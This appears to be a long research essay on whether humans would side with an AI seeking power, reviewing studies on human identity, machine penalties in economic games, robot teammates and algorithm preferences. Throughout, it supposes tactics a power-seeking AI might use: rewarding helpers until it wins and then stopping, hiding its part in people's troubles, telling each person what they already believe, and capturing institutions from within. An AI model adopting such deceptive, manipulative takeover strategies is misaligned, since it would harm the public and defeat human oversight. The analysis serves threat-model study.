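A person could help an AI without believing that it has desires. If it had paid its first hundred helpers on time, the next could join while thinking of it as a mechanism, much as people expect a drink from a vending machine. But a vending machine does only one thing, while an AI that had won power would face situations its payment record didn't cover. To guess whether it would still reward its helpers then, a person would need some idea of what it was trying to achieve. In 2024 most Americans seem to have had no such idea, because they did not think AI had desires. An AI could change this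 quickly by announcing its terms and keeping them, and surveys about AI in general would then be a poor guide to how people saw it.

People seem willing to believe that an AI without feelings could become powerful. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do various tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Among members of the public who gave an opinion, 79 per cent thought an AI without subjective experience could accumulate vast wealth, and 65 per cent thought it could run a political campaign. Only 35 per cent thought it could act as a fair judge, and 27 per cent thought it could serve as a therapist.

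A person who joined an AI would depend on its fairness for his safety, much as people depend on a judge's, because it might no longer need him once it had won. So someone who thought that an AI had agency but no experience could consistently believe that it would probably win and doubt that it would treat him well. In the threshold rule, he would put p high and B low, and his threshold would be higher than for a human faction he trusted more.

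It is less certain that people can be loyal only to something that has feelings. Gray, Gray and Wegner's respondents credited God with very little experience, yet many people are deeply loyal to God. People are also loyal to countries and companies. In experiments from 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people readily said a corporation intended or wanted something, but thought it odd to say that it felt joy. Still, a country or company is made up of people who can return a member's loyalty, and believers usually think God cares about them. An AI's first supporters would have little reason to think it cared about them if they thought it had no feelings, though some users do become attached to chatbots.

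A lack of loyalty to the AI would not by itself add to K, but it would affect how long supporters stayed. Someone who joined an AI purely for what it offered would have little reason to stand by it after a setback, the way the Tlaxcalans stood by Cortés, and would probably leave once its chances fell below his threshold.

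## Test whether a nonhuman rival makes people stand together as humans

People who see an AI as a contender for power might start to think of themselves as humans first. If old enemies then saw each other as "us", joining the AI would feel like betraying everyone. In a 1987 speech to the United Nations, Ronald Reagan similarly speculated that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat.

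Such a shift would widen the gap between a person's two thresholds, because a stronger sense of being human would raise K for joining the AI and warmer feelings towards foreigners would lower K for joining a foreign human faction. In the invented example where K is 2 for the human rival and 6 for the AI, changing them to 1 and 7 would widen the gap from 20 to 30 percentage points.

### How a larger group absorbs old rivals

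The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio described how this could happen in their common ingroup identity model. People favour members of their own group, but they belong to many groups, and circumstances affect which one they have in mind. If members of two rival groups come to think of themselves as one larger group, they should start to favour each other too. They can do this without giving up their old groups. For example, someone can think of a neighbour as both American and Latin American, which psychologists call a dual identity.

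Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, list several ways that uniting groups under a shared identity can go wrong. People tend to treat their own group as the standard for the larger one and look down on members who depart from it. A feeling of unity can make people like a disadvantaged group more but weaken their motivation to act on its behalf. Minorities may also resist a shared identity that would replace their own. A call to stand together as humans could meet the same resistance. If it came from a government that had persecuted some of its citizens, those citizens might take "humanity" to mean the government and its friends.

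In their own experiment, Jeboda and colleagues had 658 White Americans who were not of Latin American descent each hold a five-round conversation with a language model. The model argued either that Latin American immigrants and other residents were all one group, that immigrants could be both American and Latin American, or that the groups were distinct. A control group discussed technology in daily life. The first two kinds of conversation made participants less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group, and those participants were more willing to help. But there was no clear effect on behaviour, which the researchers measured by whether people signed up for emails about organisations that assist immigrants.

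### Robots and prejudice between humans

Under the model, the presence of machines should make the differences between humans seem smaller. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue that Christians and Muslims have different beliefs but are both made of flesh and blood. They tested the prediction in six studies with a stated total of 3,312 participants, although the samples they report add up to 3,022.

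In Study 1, 181 online participants rated how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants, and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. Those more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about the human groups (a correlation of −0.18), less likely to refuse them as neighbours (−0.16) and less hostile to immigrants (−0.25). These correlations are weak and cannot show what caused what. In follow-up analyses, the researchers expressed each answer relative to the same person's average. This common procedure can produce negative correlations by itself, because answers above a person's average require others below it.

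Study 2 was an experiment in which participants read either an article about robots taking more and more human jobs or one claiming that robots were a fad and jobs were safe. The researchers excluded 75 people who answered questions about the article wrongly, which left 323. Those who had read about advancing robots reported less anxiety about the human groups and rejected fewer of the four as neighbours (0.38 on average, against 0.59). Both differences were about 0.22 standard deviations and only just statistically significant. The difference in hostility to immigrants was 0.19 standard deviations and not significant. There was no neutral article, so it is unclear whether the alarming article lowered prejudice or the reassuring one raised it.

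The next study, with 599 people, used a subtler reminder. Everyone rated how they would feel about members of the four groups as a child's spouse, a manager, a politician, a surgeon and a military commander, on a scale from 1 to 100. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher than the others did. The study can't show whether their attitudes changed or whether they gave higher ratings only because they were comparing the groups with a robot.

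In Study 4, 729 participants acted as treasurer of a future community and divided an imaginary $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, whose photographs they saw. When all the members were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some members were robots, the gap shrank to $1.29, a reduction worth about 3 per cent of an average bonus. The corresponding gap for Asian workers fell from $2.58 to $1.18, but this change was not statistically significant.

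The last two studies tested whether panhumanism explained these results. In Study 5, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted 12 groups, including Muslims, Catholics, immigrants and political extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate one. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in their own box. People who included more groups were also less prejudiced, but the robot essay had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the sorting task may have distracted participants. Alternatively, people who already felt close to other groups may have been less prejudiced to begin with, and the essay may have changed only how participants sorted the groups.

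For Study 6, the researchers recruited 607 people and deliberately included many Black and Hispanic Americans. Some read that robots might soon be marrying people and running for office. To measure panhumanism, the researchers asked participants which of several pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity", overlapping to different degrees, matched their view. Those who had read about robots chose circles that overlapped more, by about two-thirds of a step on a six-step scale, and rated the human outgroups 5.2 points higher out of 100. The effects were similar across racial groups. But the text also asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which may have suggested the answer.

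Across the studies, the average effect on prejudice was 0.26 standard deviations, which would make a typical person in the robot condition less prejudiced than about 60 per cent of the control group. Three of the studies were preregistered, which reduces the chance that the researchers chose their analyses after seeing the data. No independent replication appears to have been published. In VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think*, the sociologist Enakshi Dua objects that racism also involves implicit biases, which the studies do not address, and that online surveys leave out people without internet access.

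### Experience with AI

Jackson's participants mostly imagined robots. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, asked whether people who work with AI feel closer to humanity. They surveyed three Chinese samples (806, 886 and 981 people) and a mixed sample of 90 Chinese and 87 Americans. They distinguished AI experience, meaning hands-on use that requires some understanding of how the technology works, from exposure to simple products.

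In the first sample, experience correlated with identification with humankind at 0.30, and exposure barely correlated with it (0.06). In the third, experience still predicted identification after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, travel abroad and fear of losing jobs to AI. Greater exposure went with slightly weaker identification. In the mixed sample, the correlation between experience and identification was 0.36 among the Chinese participants and 0.71 among the Americans.

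For the Chinese samples, Wang and Peng subtracted each person's score for identifying with Chinese people from their score for identifying with all humans. A high result could therefore mean that someone felt unusually close to humanity, or only that they felt less attached to their country. Wang and Peng subtracted nothing in the mixed sample, so a person who tended to choose high numbers would have appeared both experienced with AI and devoted to humanity. This may partly explain why the American correlation was so large.

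The researchers acknowledge that correlations cannot show that experience with AI strengthens human identity. Curiosity, for example, may lead people both to seek out new technology and to take an interest in foreigners. The first two surveys also date from June 2020 and January 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

Wang and Peng argue that people treat another category as an outgroup only if it is both similar to their own and close to it. Fans of Berkeley's football team compare it with Stanford's football team, but not with Stanford's baseball team, which is too different, or with a football team from another division, which is too distant. To apply this to AI, they asked people how humanlike they found it and how close they thought it was to human ability. People with more AI experience rated it higher on both, and people who gave higher ratings identified more closely with humankind.

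The theory fits Tajfel and Turner's view that groups compete with groups they find comparable, but it is hard to reconcile with Jackson's argument that people unite because robots differ from all of them. Jackson's argument implies that a more alien machine should unite people more, whereas the theory implies that a machine that seems too alien or too advanced should unite them less.

The paper also contains some evidence from a real threat to all of humanity, COVID-19. Wang and Peng measured both identities in small Chinese samples in January 2020 and again in June, after the outbreak. The average score for identifying with the Chinese rose from 37.9 to 41.4 on a scale from 9 to 45, while identification with humankind showed no clear change. Although the threat was shared, people seem to have drawn closer to their own country. But an AI might affect people differently, because a virus has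 no aims and the pandemic also set governments against each other.

### Machines that divide people

Automation can also turn people against each other. In a study of 37 countries over 42 years, Jackson and colleagues found that explicit prejudice grew most where automation advanced fastest, partly because unemployment rose. They also cite studies in which reminders of automation made people feel less secure and more threatened by immigrants. In a 2020 article, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz likewise linked concern about automation to negative feelings about immigration.

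Jackson and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how people think of the machines. Humanoid robots may look like a rival group, while a self-checkout till looks like an economic change that leaves people competing for fewer jobs. People may not realise that machines have replaced them. Castelo told VICE that politicians often blame unemployment on foreigners and immigrants. An AI seeking power could encourage the same mistake by hiding its part in people's troubles.

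People can also sort machines into their existing human groups. In HRI Podcast's *Robots And Racism* (2019), a researcher describes showing German participants a picture of a robot with either a German or a Turkish name. The participants rated the same robot more favourably when it had the German name and seemed to come from a German maker. If an American and a Chinese AI competed for power, many people might think of them as American and Chinese and feel no need to unite as humans.

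Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, identified another way machines could weaken solidarity. They argue that when a machine seems to have emotions, people see it as more like a human. Because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, they come to see humans in general as having less of a mind too. The researchers call this assimilation-induced dehumanization.

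In the first experiment, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or run an obstacle course. Those who watched it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsules (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale). In the second, with 451 people, watching the robot dance led participants to see other people as less human, by a third of a point on a similar scale. But when participants also read that the robot had infrared and X-ray vision, watching it dance instead led them to rate people as more human.

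Dolan (2025) describes the remaining experiments in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*. Among 651 people, a fictional therapy program that responded to emotions led participants to dehumanise others, but a medical program with advanced reasoning did not. In a study of 280 people, those who had read about emotionally capable AI were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one, even after reading about poor conditions at Amazon. In the last experiment, 331 people could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of a company's customer service staff. They were less likely to donate if they had read that the company's virtual assistant was good with emotions.

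The effects were small, the choices were minor, and nobody in the experiments was deciding whether to desert other people. Under the theory, the superhuman abilities of an AI seeking power might make people value each other more, but the conversations it used to win helpers might make other humans seem less worth protecting. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) advises companies to emphasise how AI differs from people, and a government trying to rally its citizens against an AI could do the same.

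### How much being human counts

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species. Strongly speciesist people may refuse to side with an AI even if they feel no particular affection for other humans.

Adults seem to value a human life far more than an animal's. In a 2021 study by Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, almost all adults said they would save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs. Children aged five to nine favoured humans much less. But personal attachment can outweigh this preference. In 2013 Richard Topolski and colleagues asked people to imagine a runaway bus heading for their pet and a person. About four in ten said they would save their pet over a foreign tourist, but very few would save it over a close relative. To someone attached to an AI, the people it threatens may be more like the tourist than the relative.

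*Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) extended the term "speciesism" to the treatment of humanoid robots. Other evidence on how people treat machines is mixed. *Competent but Rigid* (2023), a study of AI in group decisions, found that several participants did not want an AI as an equal in their group, however good the technology became. *A moral Turing test* argues that the labels "human" and "AI" may be enough to produce favouritism, particularly on moral questions, because people do not regard an AI as a moral agent. But Zhuang and colleagues found no such favouritism in their experiment on dividing resources.

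People can also take a machine's side against humans when they share a team with it. In the four experiments of *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, participants joined arbitrary teams of humans and robots in a reaction-time game. They felt more empathy for their teammates and more pleasure at the other team's misfortunes, and these biases were about as strong towards robots as towards humans. Making the robots look more human had no effect. However, participants took extra pleasure in the misfortune of an opponent who had been the slowest member of the losing team only if that opponent was human. Being human seems to have mattered little here, but participants gave up nothing by supporting a robot and were not asked to choose between their team and humanity.

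### How groups treat their own deserters

Other people's sense of belonging to humanity could raise a person's K even if he didn't share it, because they would be the ones to shun him. In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens reported that Belgian students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but rated unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. They called this the black sheep effect. The usual explanation is that a bad member damages the group's reputation, so the others distance themselves from him. In a 1993 study of sports fans, Nyla Branscombe and colleagues found the effect mainly among those strongly attached to their group.

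Harsh opinions can lead to punishment. In a 2004 study of a gift-giving game by Mizuho Shinada and colleagues, cooperative participants spent more to punish uncooperative members of their own group than uncooperative outsiders. In a 2006 experiment in Papua New Guinea, Helen Bernhard and colleagues instead found that punishers cared mainly about whether the victim belonged to their own group, regardless of the offender's group. Both patterns would make people more inclined to punish someone who helped an AI harm people, since he and his victims would all be human.

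Outside the laboratory, groups have punished deserters far more severely. Historians estimate that the French killed about 9,000 suspected collaborators without proper trials around the liberation of 1944. Most of the risk of being killed came from the collaborators' side losing, so it counts towards C, not K.

The black sheep effect would make joining an AI harder than joining a human rival only if people thought of humanity as the group the defector had betrayed. If an AI helped one nation defeat another, a citizen of the winning nation who worked for the AI might be a hero at home.

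### From warmer feelings to refusing a winning AI

Most of the studies on panhumanism measured how warmly people felt towards foreigners. To affect a decision about joining an AI, that warmth would have to become loyalty to humans as a group, strong enough to make people give up a reward or accept danger. Jeboda and colleagues could not clearly detect a change in behaviour even when people only had to sign up for emails.

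The robots in these experiments also did not offer people anything. They threatened people's jobs in general, or lived beside them as workers. An AI that needed helpers would offer safety or money to some people and not others, and those who could escape the threat this way would no longer share it with everyone else. A shared ethnic identity did not stop Sunni insurgents in Iraq from joining the state, and identification with humanity may be weaker than such ties. In Wang and Peng's first sample, the average score for identification with humankind was about 13 points below the score for identification with the Chinese, on the scale from 9 to 45.

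Suppose thinking about machines raised people's thresholds for joining an AI by 0.26 standard deviations, the size of the effect Jackson and colleagues found on prejudice. If the standard deviation is 10 to 20 percentage points, as assumed for the Tajik informers, thresholds would rise by about 3 to 5 points. This rough estimate assumes that feelings carry over fully into decisions, which they probably don't. But it could still be too low, because an AI that was really taking power would remind people that they are human far more strongly than a paragraph about robots does.

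The average may also hide a few people with very strong convictions. Wang and Peng cite rescuers who helped Jews escape the Holocaust and explained that they belonged to "the human family". The rescuers risked death for strangers while Germany seemed likely to win. A higher chance of victory or a larger reward may not have mattered to them at all, and they would probably refuse to side with an AI in the same way. But they were a tiny minority in occupied Europe, where far more people neither helped Jews nor joined the Germans.

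## Compare an AI partner with a human stranger and with a human rival

Economic games are a better guide than measures of feeling to whom people would deal with, because participants earn or lose real money depending on how they treat a partner. Researchers have run many of these games with machine partners and usually find that people cooperate less with a machine than with a human.

The human partner in these experiments, though, is normally an anonymous stranger whom participants have no reason to dislike. Someone deciding whether to join an AI would compare it with a particular human faction, which he might already fear or despise. He could prefer a stranger to the AI and still prefer the AI to that faction. Only a few experiments have compared a machine with a human from a rival group, and they involve guessing games and welfare offices rather than wars.

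### Trusting a machine and cheating one

The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a machine than with a human in the same game. The Trust game shows how it can arise. The first player, the opener, can either end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player, the responder. The responder then either gives each player 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the opener with nothing.

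An opener's decision is more like joining a side than a responder's is, since the opener gives up something safe and then depends on another's goodwill. The responder decides whether to give up 30 points to be fair to someone who has just trusted him. The threshold rule applies to the opener if p is the chance that the responder will be fair. He would gain 40 points (B) on top of his safe 30 if treated fairly, and lose the 30 (C) if cheated. With no identity cost, he should trust the responder if he puts the chance of fair treatment above 30/70, or 43 per cent. If relying on a machine caused him discomfort worth 7 points (K), his threshold would be 37/70, or 53 per cent.

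In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared 600 people recruited in Japan in 2021 with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one game, either the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by letting the other cooperate alone. Half of the participants played against another person and half against an AI. Those who played against the AI read that its developers wanted it to care about outcomes much as people do. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

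| Game and role | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, opener | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Trust game, responder | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |

American responders were less than half as likely to be fair to an AI as to a human. Distrust can't explain this, because the AI had already cooperated when they chose. The difference seems to come from guilt. Participants rated their guilt afterwards from 0 to 6, and Americans who had taken everything from an AI averaged 0.7, against 2.5 for Japanese participants who had done the same. Americans felt worse about exploiting a human than an AI, while Japanese participants felt much the same either way.

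The penalty among Japanese responders was 10 points and not statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 100 responders, so there may still be a small penalty in Japan. The difference between the countries is clearer, and it suggests that no single figure for people's extra reluctance to side with an AI would be right everywhere.

In both countries, openers, who are the closest to recruits, trusted the AI at least as often as they trusted a human. This is some evidence that relying on a machine does little to threaten people's sense of identity when no other considerations are involved. But the AI was described in humanlike terms, the openers risked well under a dollar, and both datasets are from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were in wide use.

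The responders' behaviour might matter more after someone had joined. If Americans feel little guilt about cheating a machine, a man who had gone over to an AI might desert it more readily than he would a human leader. This wouldn't raise his threshold for joining and could even lower it, since leaving would be easier.

### What other people are expected to think

People may also treat machines worse because they expect nobody to mind. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) investigated this in five online studies with 7,917 people, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. In their game, a Helper has some money and can split it equally with a Beneficiary who has none. A Punisher sees what the Helper does and, if the Helper keeps everything, can give up a quarter of his own money to make the Helper lose half of his. Then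 a Trustor, who knows how the Helper or the Punisher behaved, decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

A bot or a human could fill any role except the Trustor's. Since a bot has no use for money, the researchers first asked 299 people what they thought of the arrangement. On average, respondents disagreed that bots feel a desire for money but agreed that bots behave as if they wanted it.

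In the main experiment, 86 per cent of Helpers shared with a human Beneficiary and 59 per cent with a bot. Punishers acted against 48 per cent of Helpers who gave a human nothing, but only 27 per cent of those who gave a bot nothing. Trustors sent 14 per cent of their money to Helpers who had refused a human and 27 per cent to Helpers who had refused a bot.

The results for Helpers who did share matter more to the question of joining an AI. Trustors sent them 63 per cent of their money if the Beneficiary was a bot and 68 per cent if it was human, a difference that could be due to chance. So people forgave neglect of a machine, but they did not think much worse of someone for helping one. Damage to reputation is part of K, and helping the bot caused little of it. However, the bot hadn't harmed anyone, and Helpers who shared with it gave away only their own money. People would judge a helper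 differently if the bot were trying to overthrow their government.

Makovi and colleagues then examined whether beliefs about other people's opinions affected trust. Trustors who thought that more people agreed that Helpers should share gave a larger reward for sharing, and participants generally underestimated how many agreed. In two further experiments, some Trustors learned that most people in an earlier study had said that Helpers should share. This message had a clear effect in only one condition of each experiment. In one experiment, it increased the extra trust that bots earned by sharing with humans from 44 to 55 percentage points. In the other, it increased the extra trust that humans earned by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points. The analysis excluded people who did not believe the message.

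These results suggest that opinion about how to treat machines is still unsettled, so people look to each other for guidance. During an attempted takeover, a government could raise K by convincing people that nearly everyone considers helping the AI shameful, and the AI could lower K by making its supporters visible.

### Machines that look after their own interests

The machine penalty also depends on how the machine behaves. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 participants played several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in each. Participants exchanged messages with their partner before choosing, and knew whether the partner was a human or a machine. The machines ran on large language models, and the researchers gave each one of three characters. Some were cooperative and aimed to help their partner,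 some were selfish, and some were fair, meaning they balanced their own interest against the common interest with a slight preference for their own.

Participants cooperated about as often with the fair agent, which sometimes broke its promises to cooperate, as with humans. The difference of 0.11 standard deviations was not statistically significant. They cooperated less with the cooperative agent than with humans, by 0.52 standard deviations, although it kept all its promises. They cooperated least with the selfish agent, 0.97 standard deviations less than with humans.

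The researchers also paid participants for correctly guessing how often other people in the same situation had cooperated. Participants who had played with the fair agent guessed highest, above those who had played with humans. Guesses about the cooperative agent split into two groups, as if some participants expected everyone to return its cooperation and others expected everyone to exploit it. Participants' guesses predicted their own cooperation better than any of their opinions of the partner did, which fits Makovi and colleagues' findings on perceived norms.

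The three agents differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned, as well as in how often they kept their word, so the experiment does not show that an AI gains by breaking promises. The selfish agent's poor result does not show a machine penalty either, because the experiment did not compare it with an equally selfish human. But the cooperative agent's result suggests that people take advantage of machines that seem obliging, and an AI contending for power would not seem obliging. The penalty in games with obliging machines may therefore overstate how much worse an AI like that would do than a human with the same offer. Such an AI would probably still lose support if it behaved selfishly.

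People also seem not to mind a machine in a group that is mostly human. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put participants into groups of four for ten rounds of a public-goods game. Each member received 100 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pot, which grew by half and was then split equally among all four. Three members were people, and the fourth was always a computer program, which the researchers labelled as an AI for some groups and as a human for others.

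Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would contribute less in groups with a labelled AI. In the final sample of 236 people, the average difference was 0.4 tokens, and an unplanned test ruled out a difference of more than 5. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, but excluding them did not change the main finding.

The design gave participants little opportunity to discriminate against the AI. They saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth member had paid in. Each token a participant paid in also returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so holding money back to spite the AI would have cost the two other humans, combined, twice as much as it cost the AI. Mutzner and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Makovi and others found a penalty when participants thought that all their partners were machines. In that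 study, letting group members punish each other reduced the penalty, and letting them both punish and reward each other, as an AI that had acquired some power could do, removed it.

### Learning to choose the bot

In the games described so far, the experimenters chose each participant's partner. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) let participants choose for themselves, in three studies with 975 people from Britain and the United States. In each round, a participant acting as selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could send both candidates a question and read their answers, then either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. Invested points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to give back. The other candidate got nothing.

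Half of the candidates in the mixed groups were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The researchers told the bots the rules but gave them no advice on how to play. In the first study, the bots gave back 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots also wrote longer messages and were better at keeping their promises.

Selectors in that study did not know which candidates were bots, and they chose bots 41 per cent of the time and humans 45 per cent. They could have earned more by picking whichever candidate wrote the longer message. They seem to have mixed up the two, so that disappointment with humans lowered their expectations of bots and good experiences with bots raised their expectations of humans.

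In the second study, some groups saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a human or a bot. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups chose a bot 36 per cent of the time and a human 53 per cent. In the last five of the ten rounds, they chose a bot 54 per cent of the time and a human 39 per cent. The rest of the time, they kept their points.

These rates understate how strong the preferences were, because candidates came in random pairs and a selector sometimes met two bots or two humans. With five of each in a group, about 56 per cent of pairs would contain one bot and one human. If selectors invested equally often whatever the pair, then in mixed pairs they chose the human about 60 per cent of the time and the bot 29 per cent at the start, and the human 33 per cent and the bot 60 per cent later on. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, but it implies a nearly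 complete reversal.

The early avoidance of bots is the best evidence in these games that people avoid bots because they are not human. In the first two rounds, selectors expected 13.7 points back from a bot and 12.1 from a human, although this difference was not statistically significant. On those averages, someone who cared only about money would have picked the bot, yet most picked the human. Selectors may instead have felt less sure of their guesses about bots and preferred the more familiar gamble.

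Whatever caused the reluctance, a better offer overcame it within a few rounds. The same early bias and reversal appeared in the third study, which lasted 18 rounds. Human candidates did little to win selectors back. In the second study, they started to return less, which made up for being chosen less often.

The selectors learned from the results they saw after every round. A person who joined an AI in a struggle for power might get to choose only once, before seeing whether it kept its promises to those who helped it win. He could learn from how it had treated people in smaller matters. But while the bots in the experiment were generous by default, an AI that wanted power would have a reason to be generous until it had won and then stop.

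### Robot teammates and human opponents

The psychologist Marlena Fraune ran the experiments closest to a choice between an AI and a rival human group. In *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), she placed 81 students at New Mexico State University in teams of two humans and two robots, which competed against similar teams at guessing the prices of household goods. After each round, a member of the winning team gave every player a blast of noise. This member had to choose a different volume for each player, from 80 to 135 decibels, so sparing one player meant giving another a louder blast. A chart showed that 120 decibels was the threshold of pain, and the experimenter said that the blasts were about as unpleasant for the robots as for people. Nobody actually heard anything louder than 100 decibels.

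Participants gave softer noise blasts to their robot teammates than to their human opponents. This was true of both humanoid robots that greeted them in English and disc-shaped robots, built like robot vacuum cleaners, that only beeped. Within each team, participants gave humans softer blasts than robots, but team membership affected the volume much more than being human did. Fraune reports that earlier experiments produced the same pattern, and that it did not matter whether a team of four had one robot or three.

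The students' stated feelings were less clear. On a scale from 1 (dislike) to 7 (like), they gave human teammates an average of 6.2, robot teammates 5.64 and human opponents 5.57. They felt less positive emotion towards disc-shaped robots on their own team than towards the humans on the other team. So they protected their robot teammates and hurt the human opponents instead, even though they did not like the robots any better.

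They also seem to have protected the robots without thinking of them as equal to humans. Fraune writes that participants credited robot teammates with more agency and experience than human opponents, but the average ratings she reports show the opposite (for agency, 4.22 for robot teammates and 5.54 for human opponents on a seven-point scale). This bears on whether people can be loyal to something they think has little inner life. Participants who felt that they and their robot teammates were a group gave those robots softer blasts, but such feelings did not predict how they treated opponents. Fraune takes this to mean that participants acted out of closeness to their own team rather than hostility to the other.

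One weakness is that the computer made opponents' blasts louder than teammates', so participants may have been retaliating against the other team. But in an earlier study, Fraune found that people favoured their own side just as much before they had heard any blasts from others. A more serious limit is that both teams had the same mixture of humans and robots. A student who spared his robot was still on a human's side, so nobody had to choose between humans and machines.

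Agreement may work much as team membership did for Fraune's students. In the dot-guessing experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, agreement from an AI had about as much effect as agreement from a human. This suggests that participants would have given better treatment to an AI that agreed with them than to a human who did not, but no participant had to choose between the two.

The researchers also measured how much participants in the AI group trusted AI, how familiar they were with it and their general opinion of it. None of these predicted how strongly a participant favoured an AI that agreed with them. Opinion polls about AI may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat a particular AI, at least when little is at stake.

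Agreement about who should hold power matters more than agreement about dots, and an AI might win it more easily than a human faction. A party or an army has a public programme, which some potential supporters will dislike. An AI could talk to each person separately and stress whatever that person already believed. But people who compared their conversations would notice, and might then think the AI had no convictions.

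### Officials from another group

The experiments with robots create rival groups in a laboratory, whereas Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, used a division that already existed among participants. In October 2020 they asked 970 people in the United States to imagine applying for welfare benefits and to choose between two reviewers, three times. Each reviewer was either a government official or an algorithm, with up to six years of training. The descriptions of officials also included race and gender.

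Respondents were on average 10 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm. Training mattered much more, as a reviewer with five or six years of it was 30 points more likely to be chosen than one with less than a year. People expected the AI to be more efficient than officials but less able to treat applicants equitably.

Gaozhao and colleagues predicted that people from minorities would prefer AI when no official shared their race or gender. Black respondents preferred Black officials. When none was available, they had no clear preference between the AI and other officials. The results did not support the prediction, but the general preference for humans also seems to have disappeared. The typical respondent was a white man, so the results for Black respondents rest on fewer people, and the study could have missed a moderate preference in either direction.

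Other research suggests that distrust of humans can lead people to prefer machines. Gaozhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Miller and Keiser, in which Black citizens, but not white citizens, tended to rate automation above police officers at issuing traffic tickets. In four studies in the United States and Singapore, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2021) found that drawing people's attention to racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic made them more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first.

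These findings resemble those for the Tajiks in Afghanistan, who barely distinguished between kinds of outsiders. If a person already sees a human faction as outsiders, the fact that an AI isn't human may add little or nothing to their K.

But a welfare algorithm is a tool of the government, and someone who prefers it is not choosing a new ruler. People are drawn to it mainly because it has no stake in the outcome. An AI that wanted power would have one, although it might still seem neutral in quarrels between human groups. That apparent neutrality could matter a lot to a member of a persecuted minority.

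### What small stakes and assigned teams leave out

The sums in these games were tiny, and it is unclear how the results would change with larger ones. In the early rounds, Jiang's selectors preferred humans although they expected about 1.6 points less from them, on a stake of 10. Suppose that their reluctance to choose a bot, K, was worth exactly that much, and that B and C each equal the stake. Then the threshold for the bot was higher by 1.6/20, or 8 percentage points. With a larger stake, the gap would stay at 8 percentage points only if K grew in proportion. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to run the same game at very different stakes.

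The real K could also be far larger than these games can detect. When a selector picked a bot, the human candidate he passed over got no money. But he did not know that person, the loss was small, and his friends and family would never hear of it. So his choice involved hardly any of the disloyalty of joining an AI against other people.

Another problem is that the experimenter assigned Fraune's teams. Her students never switched sides, and the robots were on their side from the start, whereas an AI trying to win people over would normally begin as an outsider. The results are therefore better evidence about people who already work with an AI than about people it has yet to recruit. Those who already work with it could include the staff who run its computers or soldiers who depend on it, and they might be slow to turn against it.

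Assignment also removes responsibility. A student who protects the robot on his team is doing what teammates do, and can tell himself that he had no say. Someone who volunteers for an AI's side doesn't have that excuse, and other people are likely to judge him more harshly. But many people who served occupiers and usurpers did not volunteer either. They already held their posts when the new power arrived, and they kept doing their jobs. If an AI took over an institution from the inside, the institution's employees would be in a similar position, and keeping their posts might feel more like staying on a team than changing sides.

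## Judge whether disgust and moral refusal would withstand rewards

Nothing in the economic games was repulsive, and participants who avoided bots at first came round to them after a few rounds of better pay. But the threshold rule fails for anyone who finds an AI so revolting, or thinks helping one so wrong, that no reward would persuade them. Anyone estimating how many people an AI could recruit would have to exclude such people rather than raise everyone's threshold slightly.

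### Disgust, eeriness and condemnation

People use the word "disgust" for at least three reactions. Bodily disgust is the recoil from rotten food or open sores, with nausea and gagging. Eeriness is unease about something that seems slightly off and might be dangerous. Moral condemnation is the judgement that something is wrong, which may come with anger or with little feeling.

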